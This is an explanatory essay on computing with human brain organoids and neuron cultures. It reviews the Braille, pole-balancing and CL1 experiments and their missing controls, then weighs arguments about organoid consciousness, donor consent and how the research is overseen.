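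In this experiment, the tissue itself changed in a way that helped with the task. No trained readout translated its firing into movements, so the improvement cannot have come from refitted weights, as it might have in Brainoware. But the algorithm also learned which pairs of neurons were worth stimulating. The random condition stimulated five neurons at a time instead of two, so some of the performance gap could come from that difference. Stimulating random pairs would show whether it did.

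The organoids lost whatever they had learned during the 45-minute rest, after which their performance was back at its starting level. Keith Hengen, a biologist at Washington University in St. Louis who was not involved in the study, still found it significant that tissue without dopamine, senses or a body could adapt to a control problem. David Haussler, one of the study's leaders, thinks longer-lasting learning will probably require organoids that include several brain regions. He says the group wants to advance brain research and medicine, not to replace computers with brain tissue.

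### Reading Braille with human organoids

In October 2026 a team at the University of Bristol published an experiment closer in design to Brainoware. A robot arm slid a touch sensor over the 26 Braille letters, and software converted 1,300 recordings into pulses for human organoids at FinalSpark, each about half a millimetre wide. The team then used a classifier to identify the letter from the number of spikes at each electrode. *Encoding tactile stimuli for Braille recognition with organoids* reports an average accuracy of about 61% for single organoids and 83% when the classifier received the responses of three, compared with 3.85% for guessing.

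The published study includes a control that would have been very useful for Brainoware. The team gave the pulse patterns directly to the same classifier, without the organoids, and it reached 82% accuracy. With three organoids it reached 83%, so they added almost nothing to accuracy under normal conditions. A single organoid lost much of the information in its input, but the team interprets the similar scores as a sign that the three together preserved it.

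It makes a stronger claim about robustness. When the team corrupted half of the channels, the three-organoid system was more accurate than the direct classifier under all four kinds of disturbance:

| Disturbance | Pulse patterns alone | Three organoids |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 83% |
| Gaussian noise | 55% | 83% |
| Uniform noise | 67% | 82% |
| Missing data | 59% | 72% |
| Outliers | 65% | 68% |

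But the team added these disturbances to the spike counts after the organoids had responded, so the tissue never had to filter out noise. Redundancy is a more likely explanation, because the classifier had three responses to each letter, and when the noise spoiled a number in one, the other two could compensate. Three copies of the pulse pattern, each corrupted separately, might provide the same protection. Without that comparison, the result does not show that living tissue is especially robust.

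Only the classifier learned in this experiment. The organoids received no feedback, and according to the paper, the study did not test whether they could learn. Tianyi Liu, who led the study, said in an interview for *Computers Made of Human Brain Tissue Identify Braille Letters In Breakthrough* (Ferreira, 2026) that her aim was to find out whether living networks could take part in processing a robot's sense of touch, not to prove that organoids understand Braille.

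### Slowing the drift in mouse neurons

Kim and colleagues, who reported in April 2026 how quickly a fitted readout goes out of date, also delayed the decline by shining a faint background light on their flat cultures of mouse neurons. The light brightened and dimmed once a second, in time with the input patterns. It made the network's bursts more regular, so the responses stayed closer to those in the training session. Accuracy remained above 60% for about six hours, up to 3.5 times as long as without the light. After that, the cultures gradually stopped responding to rapid pulses, which the light could not prevent.

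The researchers' second technique, "knowledge transplant", addresses both the cultures' short lifespans and the differences between them. They train a readout on one culture, record a few responses from another with similar spontaneous activity, and calculate how to map the second culture's activity onto the first's. The old readout then works on the new culture within minutes. Nothing moves between the two groups of cells, because the "knowledge" consists of regression weights on a computer and the neurons are an untrained reservoir throughout. A practical advantage is that the weights can be kept after the tissue dies.

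### The CL1 and larger networks

Cortical Labs has moved fastest from experiments to products. Its CL1 costs about $35,000 and uses human neurons in flat cultures, as DishBrain did. Information Age's *This Melbourne data centre runs on human brain cells* reports 120 units at the company's site and plans for about 1,000 in Singapore, where a first rack of 20 began operating in August 2026. If each held 200,000 neurons, 1,000 units would contain 200 million, about 1/430 of the number in a human brain. These neurons would form a single network only if the company connected the units.

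In early 2026 the company released a video of a CL1 playing the shooting game Doom. According to Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom*, the character moved clumsily and died often. Spichak reports that a graduate student programmed the system during a hackathon and that such a project takes seven to ten days. The demonstration is persuasive evidence that outsiders can use the machine, but much weaker evidence of learning, because software converts the game into pulses and the neurons' firing into moves, and a video cannot show which part of the system improved.

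The same question applies to newer demonstrations. McRae (2026) reports in *Lab-grown brains can now read Braille and guide robot dogs* that Cortical Labs and the Honda Research Institute Europe have used CL1s to steer a virtual character and control a robot dog. Thompson (2026), in *Living computers forge a 'hive mind' and work together to outsmart AI*, describes HIVE, a network of 15 CL1s that performed better and was more resilient in learning tasks. The AI in that headline appears to be a deep Q-network, a game-playing method from the 2010s. No organoid or neuron culture has come close to doing what current silicon AI can do, such as writing a working program from a description in plain English.

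Guo is also connecting more tissue. According to the New York Times, his team has built iPhone-sized devices that each hold about six organoids linked by wires, and he hopes to expand them to hundreds of neuron clusters. The article gives no performance figures. In the Bristol results, three organoids with no wires between them already gave a classifier much better information than one, so to show that the links matter, Guo's team would have to compare six connected organoids with the same six disconnected, using the same readout for both.

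## Could an organoid computer have moral status, and who oversees the research?

Whether an organoid is conscious, whether it is sentient and whether it has moral status are separate questions, though people often treat them as one. An organoid is conscious if there is something it is like to be it, it is sentient if some of its experiences feel good or bad, and it has moral status if its interests count for their own sake. *Human Brain Organoid Research and Applications* distinguishes consciousness from sentience with the possible case of an organoid that has a bare sensory experience without liking or disliking it. Such an organoid would be conscious but not sentient, and if welfare consists only of good and bad experiences, nothing could go well or badly for it.

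Even if the answer to all three questions were yes, that would not settle how much protection the tissue should get. Laboratory mice are almost certainly sentient, yet most countries allow harmful experiments on them under certain conditions. *Consciousness and the ethics of human brain organoid research* argues that scientific findings about an organoid's consciousness will not be enough to determine which protections researchers owe it.

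### The case against consciousness in organoids

Most researchers in this debate doubt that today's organoids are conscious. *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research*, Wu Tsai Neuro's report of a November 2025 meeting at the Asilomar conference centre in California, gives their usual reasons. Many scientists consider connections between the cortex and the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, essential for consciousness in mammals, and organoids lack them. Brainoware's organoids represent only the cortex, so they have no thalamus. Organoids also have no sense organs or muscles, and no internal environment to regulate.

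In *The Case Against Organoid Consciousness*, the philosophers Croxford and Bayne (2024) try to reach a similar conclusion without choosing among theories of consciousness, of which a recent review counted 22. They look for conditions that most of the theories could accept. The first is that only a brain with a history of living in a body and interacting with the world has a real chance of being conscious. Every system that we know to be conscious has such a history. Some kind of neural activity isn't enough, because many states of a living brain, such as dreamless sleep and seizures, do not support consciousness. A developing brain also needs signals from the body to strengthen some connections and prune others. For example, if a child is born with cataracts and they are removed after the age of ten, full vision cannot be restored, whereas an adult who develops cataracts regains it as soon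 as they are removed, even decades later.

One objection is that people dream while largely cut off from the world. Croxford and Bayne reply that a dreamer's brain has already had years of experience. That answers the objection, but their positive evidence is weaker than it looks. Patients who had cataracts throughout childhood can still see, though badly. Every known conscious system has a body, but this is to be expected because we recognise consciousness mainly through behaviour. A conscious organoid with no means of acting would look the same to us as an unconscious one.

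Their other condition is that only a system that represents things can be conscious. Seaweed on a beach might happen to form the word "dragon", but it represents nothing unless someone or something treats it as a word. Similarly, a pattern of firing represents a sound only if some other process uses it as a sign of that sound. Croxford and Bayne see no reason to think that anything in an isolated organoid uses firing patterns this way, and they think laptops and self-driving cars are more likely to meet this condition.

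Some theories reject both conditions. The best known is integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how strongly the parts of a system affect one another as a whole. Christof Koch, a leading supporter, has suggested that certain organoids would probably score high enough to be conscious. Croxford and Bayne answer that the theory also allows for conscious thermostats, so anyone who uses it to justify protecting organoids should protect thermostats too. *Facing the possibility of consciousness in human brain organoids*, by contrast, argues that the growing dismissal of the concern is premature.

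### The honeybee comparison

The best-known argument for concern is that the largest organoids may have enough neurons for sentience. They contain one to two million, while a honeybee, which scientists increasingly regard as possibly sentient, has about a million.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks organoids are too small to feel anything, but it gives very little reason to think that they do feel. Scientists came to suspect that bees are sentient by watching them learn, navigate and weigh rewards against risks, not by counting their neurons. An organoid does none of these things on its own. Neuron counts are a poor guide to consciousness even within one brain. The human cerebellum holds about four-fifths of the brain's neurons, yet people born without one are conscious. Hank Greely, a Stanford law professor who works with organoid researchers, also points to structure in Undark's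 *As Brain Organoid Science Grows More Complex, So Do the Questions* (2026). "Whatever else they are, they aren't brains," he says, because they lack a brain's architecture, much as a stairwell is not a skyscraper.

In any case, the comparison doesn't fit most organoid computers. An organoid of the size common in computing has around 100,000 cells, about a tenth of the number of neurons in a bee's brain. Ten of them would match the bee's total, but they would be separate clusters rather than a single brain.

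Lifespan raises a similar problem. The Asilomar report mentions organoids that survived for nearly two years, but others have now lived longer. Tangermann (2026), in *We Are Admittedly Creeped Out by These Chunks of Human Brain Matter*, describes some that an international team kept for five years to study ageing, and Arlotta's oldest at Harvard have reached seven. Organoids follow a human timetable of development, so the extra years let them form more mature cells and circuits. But a five-year-old organoid has not had the experience that a child's brain has had by that age. Age alone therefore adds little to the case for consciousness, unless cells can mature into a conscious network without input.

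### How much precaution?

Several philosophers argue that researchers should take precautions before anyone can prove that an organoid feels something. They disagree about when.

Koplin and Savulescu (2020), in *Moral Limits of Brain Organoid Research*, would require extra rules once an organoid could be conscious, because only then could it suffer. They suggest that a conscious organoid might suffer from sensory deprivation. Pain may not be the main risk, since brain tissue has no pain receptors. To decide which organoids could be conscious, they compare organoids with the human foetus. Some estimates suggest that a foetus becomes conscious at about 25 weeks of gestation and can feel pain at about 30. Koplin and Savulescu set their threshold at 20 weeks to be safe. An organoid less developed than a foetal brain of that age would need only the ordinary rules for research on human tissue.

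Beyond that point, Koplin and Savulescu would apply conditions adapted from animal research. The benefits would have to justify the possible harm, and scientists would have to use as few organoids as they could, choose the kind least able to suffer, and avoid causing severe long-term suffering unless the purpose was critically important. They do not propose a ban. They argue that even a conscious organoid would be unlikely to have a person's self-awareness or rationality, and that society already accepts some harmful research on conscious animals. They would add stricter rules for mature organoids that can interact with their surroundings. Researchers would have to screen these organoids for advanced mental abilities and meet any resulting needs, possibly including company.

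The 20-week benchmark is hard to apply. A purely cortical organoid never resembles a whole foetal brain, because it lacks the other regions. But judged by electrical activity, some organoids may have passed the benchmark years ago. In 2018 researchers in San Diego described organoids whose brain waves resembled those of premature infants, who are all older than 20 weeks. Croxford and Bayne reply that this pattern may be only a precondition for later mental development, and that the organoids were highly simplified. They may well be right, but the benchmark still needs a rule for choosing between structure and activity, because the two give opposite answers.

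Birch and Browning (2020), in *Neural Organoids and the Precautionary Principle*, reject foetal development as a benchmark. Other researchers have proposed 12 weeks as the cautious limit, because the first known projections from the thalamus reach the tissue beneath the cortex at about that time. Birch and Browning's more basic objection is that nobody knows when sentience begins in a foetus, so comparison with a foetus cannot settle whether an organoid is sentient. They propose examining the organoid itself and, if it contains a structure or mechanism that is sufficient for consciousness according to at least one serious theory of human consciousness, bringing it under the laws that protect research animals. In Britain that would mean ethical review and a weighing of harm against benefit. They answer the complaint that this would delay medicine by arguing that few people accept the same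 argument against regulating animal research.

Birch and Browning's rule deliberately sets a low bar for regulation. One theory they consider credible, by the neuroscientist Björn Merker, places the basis of consciousness in the midbrain. Few scientists support it, but because nobody can rule it out, Birch and Browning would regulate any organoid with a working midbrain of the relevant kind. Croxford and Bayne would instead require "reasonable suspicion" based on assumptions that most experts share. They also think Birch and Browning misread Merker, because his theory requires a midbrain that combines information about the body with information about the world, and an isolated organoid receives neither.

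Much of this dispute is about the consequences of misjudging whether an organoid is sentient. Treating insensible tissue like a laboratory mouse adds some paperwork and delay, while treating a sentient organoid like a skin sample could mean unnoticed suffering in thousands of copies. That favours a low threshold for protection, provided it excludes simple devices such as thermostats. Birch and Browning's rule mostly avoids this problem because it applies to organoids and looks for structures and mechanisms that theories of sentience identify in human brains. Brainoware's organoids would probably not meet even this threshold, because they have neither a thalamus nor a midbrain. However, they might contain cells like those of the subplate, a temporary layer under the developing cortex that Birch and Browning also list as a warning sign.

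### Does computing change the moral case?

Croxford and Bayne limit their argument to organoids without sensory input or motor output. They exclude organoids connected to a robot or computer, and say there may be a strong case for precaution with these. The most developed argument against organoid consciousness may therefore not apply to organoid computers.

Brainoware is a borderline case. Its organoid received pulses, but nothing the organoid did affected which pulses came next, so there was no interaction. The tissue also did not need to interpret its own firing as a sign of a speaker, because the regression did that. On both of Croxford and Bayne's conditions, Brainoware looks much more like an isolated organoid than an animal.

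The mouse organoids that balanced a pole are different, because their firing affected what input they received next. This formed a feedback loop, although only four neurons linked each organoid to the cart and pole. The loop removes one reason for ruling out consciousness, but it isn't a reason to believe the organoids were conscious, since a thermostat also has a feedback loop.

Training is another concern, because the unpredictable pulses that DishBrain received after each miss in Pong look a lot like punishment. The theory behind the pulses doesn't require them to feel bad, and even a hydrogel improved at the game, so improvement after feedback is poor evidence of suffering. But if researchers had independent grounds for thinking a culture was sentient, they would have to ask what it was like for the culture to receive thousands of these signals.

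Insoo Hyun, a bioethicist who works with Guo, is more worried about large arrays of linked organoids, and about memory and continuity of experience. Memory matters most for what an organoid could lose by dying. Koplin and Savulescu argue that a being aware of itself can have plans for the future, so even a painless death harms it. A being that lived only from moment to moment would lose less by dying, but its pain would be just as bad while it lasted. The pole-balancing organoids are far from having plans, since within 45 minutes they lost what they had learned.

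Linking organoids matters because it might turn several small systems into one large one. Better performance is not enough to show this, since three unconnected organoids outperformed one in the Braille experiment. Guo's devices join organoids with wires, but the wires can carry only a small part of each organoid's activity. Assembloids, in which neurons grow from one organoid into another, are a stronger candidate for a single system. Haussler expects longer-lasting learning to require several brain regions. Combining regions is also how an organoid would acquire a thalamus and midbrain, which Birch and Browning treat as warning signs. Engineers trying to build better organoid computers will be adding the features that ethicists want monitored.

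Koplin and Savulescu's conditions for research on possibly conscious organoids would be harder for computing to meet than for medicine. They would permit such research only if its goals could not be met with material that isn't sentient. A study of how a disease affects the developing human brain might qualify, but a computer for recognising voices would not, because ordinary software does it better. They would also require researchers to use as few organoids as the work allows, whereas companies want many units running for as long as possible. These conditions don't count against Brainoware, since Koplin and Savulescu did not think existing organoids were conscious, but computing would be among the hardest uses to defend if organoids ever came close to consciousness.

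According to Undark (2025), researchers expect flat cultures like DishBrain to have similar capabilities to organoids. Flat cultures are a less serious concern than organoids if consciousness depends on brain-like architecture. But if it depends more on interaction with an environment, a CL1 steering a robot dog deserves more attention than Brainoware. A rule that covered only three-dimensional tissue would leave out the neuron computers already on sale.

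### Testing for consciousness

Doctors face a similar problem with patients who cannot speak or move. One tool is the perturbational complexity index. A magnetic pulse stimulates the cortex, electrodes record the response, and a computer calculates how complex it is. The index is high if the activity spreads and differs from region to region, and low if it stays in one place or is the same in every region. The results agree well with other evidence of consciousness across a wide range of conditions.

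*‘Consciousnessoids’* proposes the index as a test for organoids. The index suits organoids because it doesn't require the subject to perceive, understand or do anything, and researchers could measure it with the electrode arrays they already have. The organoids that Nadimi and colleagues tested would presumably score low, because each pulse set off nearly the same burst everywhere at once.

A high score would be much harder to interpret. Researchers calibrated the index on people by checking it against their reports and behaviour, but no such check exists for an organoid. Croxford and Bayne therefore see no sound basis yet for deciding what score should count as a sign of consciousness. Birch and Browning hope markers in organoids will eventually help set policy on foetuses, but that would require solving the same problem first.

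Another test looks for a late brain response to a sound that breaks a longer pattern. Croxford and Bayne rule it out for isolated organoids, which cannot hear. If an organoid is on an electrode array, researchers could use patterns of pulses instead of sounds. A positive result would show that the tissue kept track of regularities over time, but simple software can do that too.

Lucia Melloni of Ruhr University Bochum and Stanislas Dehaene of the Collège de France published the newest proposal, an experimental framework for testing whether organoids are conscious, in *Neuron* on 11 November 2026. According to Weiler (2026), in *Wie man testen kann, ob Gehirn-Organoide Bewusstsein besitzen*, Melloni does not believe that organoids are conscious now, but she considers it conceivable in future and wants tests ready beforehand. The most useful test in the near term may be one that reliably detects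 changes, for instance when a laboratory adds a thalamus or closes a feedback loop. Such a test would not prove consciousness, but a review committee could use it to decide when to look more closely.

### Did the donors agree to this?

Every human organoid begins with someone's cells, often from a skin or blood sample. Donors commonly give broad consent, which lets researchers use the cells for many purposes without asking again. Stem cells also keep for a long time in storage, as the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Neural organoids* points out, so laboratories may use them in ways that nobody foresaw at the time of donation. For example, someone who gave blood to help find a treatment for autism may never have imagined that their cells could become part of a commercial computer.

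Participants at Asilomar thought some donors would object specifically to computing, for instance because they oppose human-machine hybrids on religious grounds or believe human brain tissue deserves a certain dignity. Other donors might worry that an organoid could hold their memories. Scientists consider this implausible, but a person can still reasonably refuse to donate because of it. However, a consent form that listed every possible use would burden donors and block valuable research.

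The meeting reached no consensus on the best form of consent. Asking new donors a separate question about computing would take little effort and would be easier to defend than relying on silence. It would not help with existing cell lines, whose donors may be impossible to trace. Donors' wishes about their own cells deserve respect even if organoids are not conscious.

### Who oversees the research?

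Existing rules cover the people and animals involved in organoid research better than the organoids themselves. In the United States, institutional review boards protect human research subjects and separate committees protect laboratory animals, but an organoid in a dish is neither. Some universities also have stem-cell committees, but these judge one proposal at a time and cannot follow a whole field. Nobody keeps a central record of how much organoid research is going on.

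In its 2021 guidelines, the International Society for Stem Cell Research asks scientists to report work on organoids in a dish but does not require a review, however complex the tissue. The society has substantially revised its guidelines only three times in 18 years. In Britain, the Human Tissue Act 2004 does not cover material that laboratories create from human cells outside the body. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics nevertheless considers new legislation premature, because organoids lack the complexity that might indicate sentience, but it recommends keeping the question under review.

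Smirnova and colleagues' organoid intelligence programme promised "embedded ethics", which WellBeing International explains as making ethical reflection part of the research from the start. Ethicists who work alongside scientists can spot a problem while an experiment is still easy to change. But they depend on the goodwill of the scientists whose work they assess, and may find it hard to tell those scientists to stop. Embedded ethics is therefore useful alongside outside review but a poor replacement for it.

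In November 2025 Pașca, Greely and 15 other experts called in *Science* for a continuing international process to watch and guide the field. According to Braingeneers' *The need for a global effort to attend to human neural organoid* (2025), the process would collect information about research on organoids, assembloids and transplants into animals, encourage debate on ethics and policy, and offer guidance. That same month Pașca and Greely brought more than 70 scientists, ethicists, patient advocates, journalists and others to Asilomar, where scientists had debated the safety of recombinant DNA in 1975.

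The report of the meeting came out in September 2026. Participants agreed on three urgent needs: continuous monitoring of the field, better communication with the public, and guidance broad enough to anticipate problems. They did not agree on what kind of organisation should do this, whether it should be new, or who would pay for it. They also did not set limits on the research. Collins reports in *Building a framework for oversight of neural organoid and assembloid research* that many felt fixed "bright lines" could hold back treatments while the science was moving so fast. They proposed triggers for mandatory review, based on some combination of size, complexity and function, but left the thresholds for later.

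Most working groups preferred guidance to binding rules, but Melloni, who attended, supports an international body to regulate organoid research. The choice between guidance and regulation matters most for computing. Several groups suggested that journals could encourage compliance with voluntary guidance by asking for proof of ethical review, and funders by attaching conditions to grants. These methods would work well on a university laboratory like Guo's, but would have much less effect on a company that pays for its own research and does not need to publish a paper to sell its machines.
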